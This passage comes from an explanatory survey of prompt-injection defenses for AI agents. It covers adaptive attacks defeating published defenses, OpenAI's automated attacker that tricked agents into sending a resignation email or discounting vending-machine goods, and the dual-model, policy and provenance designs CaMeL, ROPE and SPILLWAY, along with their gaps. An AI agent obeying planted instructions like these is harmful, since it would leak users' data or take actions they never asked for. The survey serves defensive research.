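Stricter prompts brought the average down to 14.3%, a large improvement for such a simple measure. Their effect on utility varied widely. Task completion rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Delimiters reduced attack success for all five models, while paraphrasing made two of them slightly more vulnerable. The two classifiers may have done poorly because their developers designed them to catch unsafe conversation, so their results are weak evidence about filters built specifically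 for injections.

The success of stricter prompts in Nguyen and colleagues' study doesn't contradict the 2024 finding that prompting works much less well than training, because they compared prompting with no defense at all. Guo and colleagues found that added prompts and similar measures usually helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but did little for the version they had already trained and sometimes made it worse.

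### Static tests and adaptive attacks

INFUSE uses a prepared set of attacks, but a real attacker can use an adaptive attack, revising it repeatedly to suit the particular defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defenses, including spotlighting, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

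A good score on a static test is therefore weak evidence of security, because it shows only that a defense stops the attacks on the list, most of which predate the defense. This applies to the 14.3% in INFUSE and to GPT-5-Mini's perfect score on OpenAI's fixed attacks. Guo and colleagues tested their own model by training an attacker against it, and the attacker's success rate gradually climbed.

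A defense that has been beaten in this way can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and tested whether each defense could hold, but they didn't measure how much effort it took to break. A defense that fails after a long search may still stop a criminal who plants one page and doesn't try again.

### OpenAI's retraining loop

OpenAI tries to find successful attacks before criminals do and trains the model against them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an automated attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. After several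 rounds of revision, the attacker submits its best version.

In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks that had worked, released it to all Atlas users, and used what it had learned to improve other safeguards.

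OpenAI expected this loop to reduce the risk and make attacks more expensive, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* said this cast doubt on the industry's plans for agents.

Comparing prompt injection to scams is useful but incomplete, because people differ in what fools them, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. One good attack can therefore work on many users, but a company can also protect all of them at once by retraining the model.

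In July 2026 OpenAI reported a much larger version of the loop. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. This training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 with attacks from the finished attacker, called GPT-Red.

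In a copy of the Gray Swan competition's scenarios, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to mark an expensive item down to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios. None of the human attacks from the competition still worked, though they were static and hadn't been adapted to the new model. On harder attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. OpenAI also checked that the model hadn't become less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

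An outside benchmark shows less progress. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic uses to compare companies. The comparison doesn't capture the method's full benefit, because OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5. But it suggests that training against one attacker, even a strong one, may give much less protection against others.

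In March OpenAI predicted that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist manipulation better than a person, but added that using one would not always be practical or affordable. It recommended limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, as well as training the agent to resist. OpenAI's basic assessment had not changed by July, when Wallace and colleagues wrote, after GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, that robustness "remains far from solved".

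## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Even if training can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, designers can limit what happens when the model follows it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection leads developers to expect a similar fix. Databases can enforce a separation between commands and data that language models don't have.

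A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

The post advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and then restrict those tools with ordinary code. One rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The post warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can always reword their prompts. Developers should also log tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may reveal the attack. If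 the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

In May 2026, the NCSC and partner agencies in four other countries issued joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises organizations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unintended actions, the NCSC issued interim advice to use sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports.

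*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) supports withdrawing privileges with a mathematical proof. It compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that runs the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the copy wouldn't. Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It covers leaks, but not harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file.

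This restriction means an agent can no longer answer an email it has just read. The CaMeL system tries to keep tools for actions like this available.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's parts work together.

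The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, setting out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools. The plan calls this model like a function, for example to extract a client's name from an email.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, so text in those answers can't give the privileged model new instructions.

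The interpreter also labels each value with its provenance (the source it came from) and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the call itself and the labels on its inputs. The policy for changing a password, for instance, denies the call unless the new password came from a trusted source. These checks are necessary because separating the models protects only the choice of steps, and an attacker might still corrupt the data those steps use.

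### Forwarding an invoice

As an illustration, suppose a user tells a CaMeL assistant to "forward the invoice in Ana's latest email to our accountant". The privileged model might write this plan:

1. Fetch the latest email from Ana's address.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the invoice.
3. Look up the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
4. Send the extracted invoice to that address.

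Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. The quarantined model reads it in step 2 and may be deceived, but it can only return a value, which the interpreter stores as the invoice before moving on to step 3. The plan has no step that fetches bank statements, and the privileged model, which could have written one, never reads the email.

The planted text can't change the recipient either, because the accountant's address comes from the contacts and never passes through the quarantined model. If the privileged model had taken the address from the email instead, the address would be labeled as coming from an untrusted source, and a policy requiring a trusted recipient would deny the call. This assumes that the contacts are trustworthy. If the email program added new senders automatically, a stranger might be added under the accountant's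 name.

The invoice's contents are less safe. Planted text could make the quarantined model return a different amount or bank account. The label would correctly show that the value came from Ana's email, and the policy would have to allow sending it, because the task is to forward material from that email. The accountant might then pay the attacker. A better plan would use the quarantined model only to pick out the attachment, then forward the original unchanged. The attacker could still make the model pick the wrong attachment, and no plan would help if the invoice was already forged when it arrived.

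### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, depends on the model and the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports 67%. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and without attacks, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. CaMeL and their extension of it both blocked another 17 of these harmless tasks. A further 22 failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix.

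In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies. With two models, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without policies, but only 37.5% with them. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them. The policies therefore stopped very few attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. But the test used AgentDojo's static attacks. An attacker who knew that the plan was fixed would have more reason to target the data, where the policies matter most.

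In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain. Planning first should stop all of these attacks, but two succeeded without policies. Both times, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for. Garby and colleagues also found cases in which CaMeL's labels fail to track private data, so a policy could allow the data to leak. CaMeL has no formal proof ruling out such gaps.

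Planning first also works badly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn*'s own benchmark require this, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks when *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) later tested it.

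One remedy is to write a plan with a branch for every situation the agent might meet. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, versus about 5 on AgentDojo. Agents using them kept up to 57% of the performance of unrestricted leading models. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, but a deceptive element on the screen might send the agent down the wrong branch, for example to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to mouse clicks because what a click does depends on what is on the screen.

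Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL has 28 for the AgentDojo tools that change something or send data out. Tallam and Miller warn that an organization with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Each policy also checks only one tool call at a time, so it can't express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved". Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs.

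Designers can have a system ask the user for approval instead of refusing some actions. However, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Approval can also be too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply and the software treats this as permission to send any one message, so an injection can use that permission to send private data instead. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the injected message can't go out unless it is identical to the approved one. Dongol found that even then, an attacker who could time each step might learn whether the private data matched the approved reply.

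CaMeL is also slow. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses based on prompts or filters.

### Simpler designs

Many applications don't need a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that such agents, built on current language models, can offer reliable guarantees, and they describe six designs that each give up some flexibility. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

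| Pattern | Restriction | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through retrieved data |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Change how the agent treats that document |
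| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | Falsify the values the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the data arrives, as in CaMeL | Falsify the data the program handles |
| Context-minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through retrieved data, since this pattern targets text in the prompt |

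These guarantees hold only if the surrounding software enforces the restriction, and some are weaker than they sound. A file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command can still find sensitive files and move them to a public folder. Map-reduce is stronger when the task suits it. If a separate model decides whether each file is an invoice, the worst outcome is that a malicious file is counted as one.

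Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason through ten case studies and give no utility scores. For an email and calendar assistant, they expect little loss from planning first, because an outsider's text should very rarely decide which actions to take. AgentDyn's tasks suggest that this is too optimistic for agents with broader jobs, where the user may ask the agent to carry out steps described in an email.

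### Checking values without fixing the plan

ROPE lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and checks where sensitive inputs came from. Before deployment, developers list the tools that change something or send data out, along with the inputs that could cause harm, such as a payment's recipient. For each task, a language model called the router reads the user's request and trusted account information, then decides which sources may supply each sensitive input. Accepted sources include the request itself, an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected fields in the user's records. When the agent tries to use a listed tool, ordinary code checks that each sensitive input appears in full in an accepted source.

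Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write will never reach a guarded input. They also prove that rewording the attack can't change the decision about a given value. The first proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that no outsider's values get into the protected records, and that the developers' list is complete. ROPE doesn't guard free text such as the body of a message, so in the invoice example it could protect the accountant's address but not the invoice's contents.

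On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also reduced task completion from 46.7% to 36.7%. Adaptive attacks made almost no difference. Three of ROPE's five authors also worked on AgentDyn, so the benchmark reflects the problem they set out to solve. The result depended on a strong router, Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper routers lowered task completion to between 20% and 23.3% and let more attacks through. Forbidding the router to loosen the default rules reduced attack success to zero but lowered completion further.

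Tools often return data in labeled fields, so an email's sender arrives separately from its body. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026), which has no router, accepts a recipient or account if the user named it, or if a read-only tool returned it in a field meant for identities and it doesn't also appear in free text. Fixed rules cover some other cases. Another set of rules removes suspicious instructions before the agent reads them. A second model can restore some of the calls that SPILLWAY refuses, but not if the recipient or account was in the removed text.

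The basic check always refuses an address that appears in an attacker's free text but not in the user's request. An attacker's address can still get through if one of the fixed rules or the second model accepts it. The guarantee also assumes that attackers can write only free text. This is a serious limitation for email, because anyone who sends a message also supplies the sender's address. Lim and colleagues tested this case on 126 task-attack pairs. Only one attack worked on the undefended agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it, so the test provides little evidence of how well the defense would do against stronger attacks.

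Across three models and four AgentDojo settings, agents completed an average of 54.0% of tasks without a defense, 52.2% with SPILLWAY and 39.5% with ROPE when it used the agent's own model as its router. No attack redirected an action under SPILLWAY in 2,847 attempts. These attacks were static and used a template that SPILLWAY's rules for removing text match. In tests on one model, however, no attacks succeeded against the basic check even without those rules. Lim and colleagues also replayed stronger attacks from other research, which succeeded between 0% and 1.4% of the time, but none had been adapted to SPILLWAY.

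### When the user delegates the decision

In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE blocks the payment because the account number appears only in the bill. It would block an attacker's account number for the same reason, and it cannot distinguish the two. In tests without an attack, ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 of the failed tasks. In 83 of those, the value the agent needed came only from text that an outsider could have written.

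Garby and colleagues chose differently for their own agent, Randori, which they built on a programming language with mathematically proven controls on data flow. Its planning model can declare outside data trustworthy when the task requires it. Randori completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's original evaluation included a similar failure, which its designers considered outside the scope of their defense.

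Garby and colleagues consider such cases a limit of provenance-based defenses in general, because the agent would have to judge from the file's wording that the payment was suspicious. When they stopped Randori from trusting outside data, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that required the agent to read a file and act on it.
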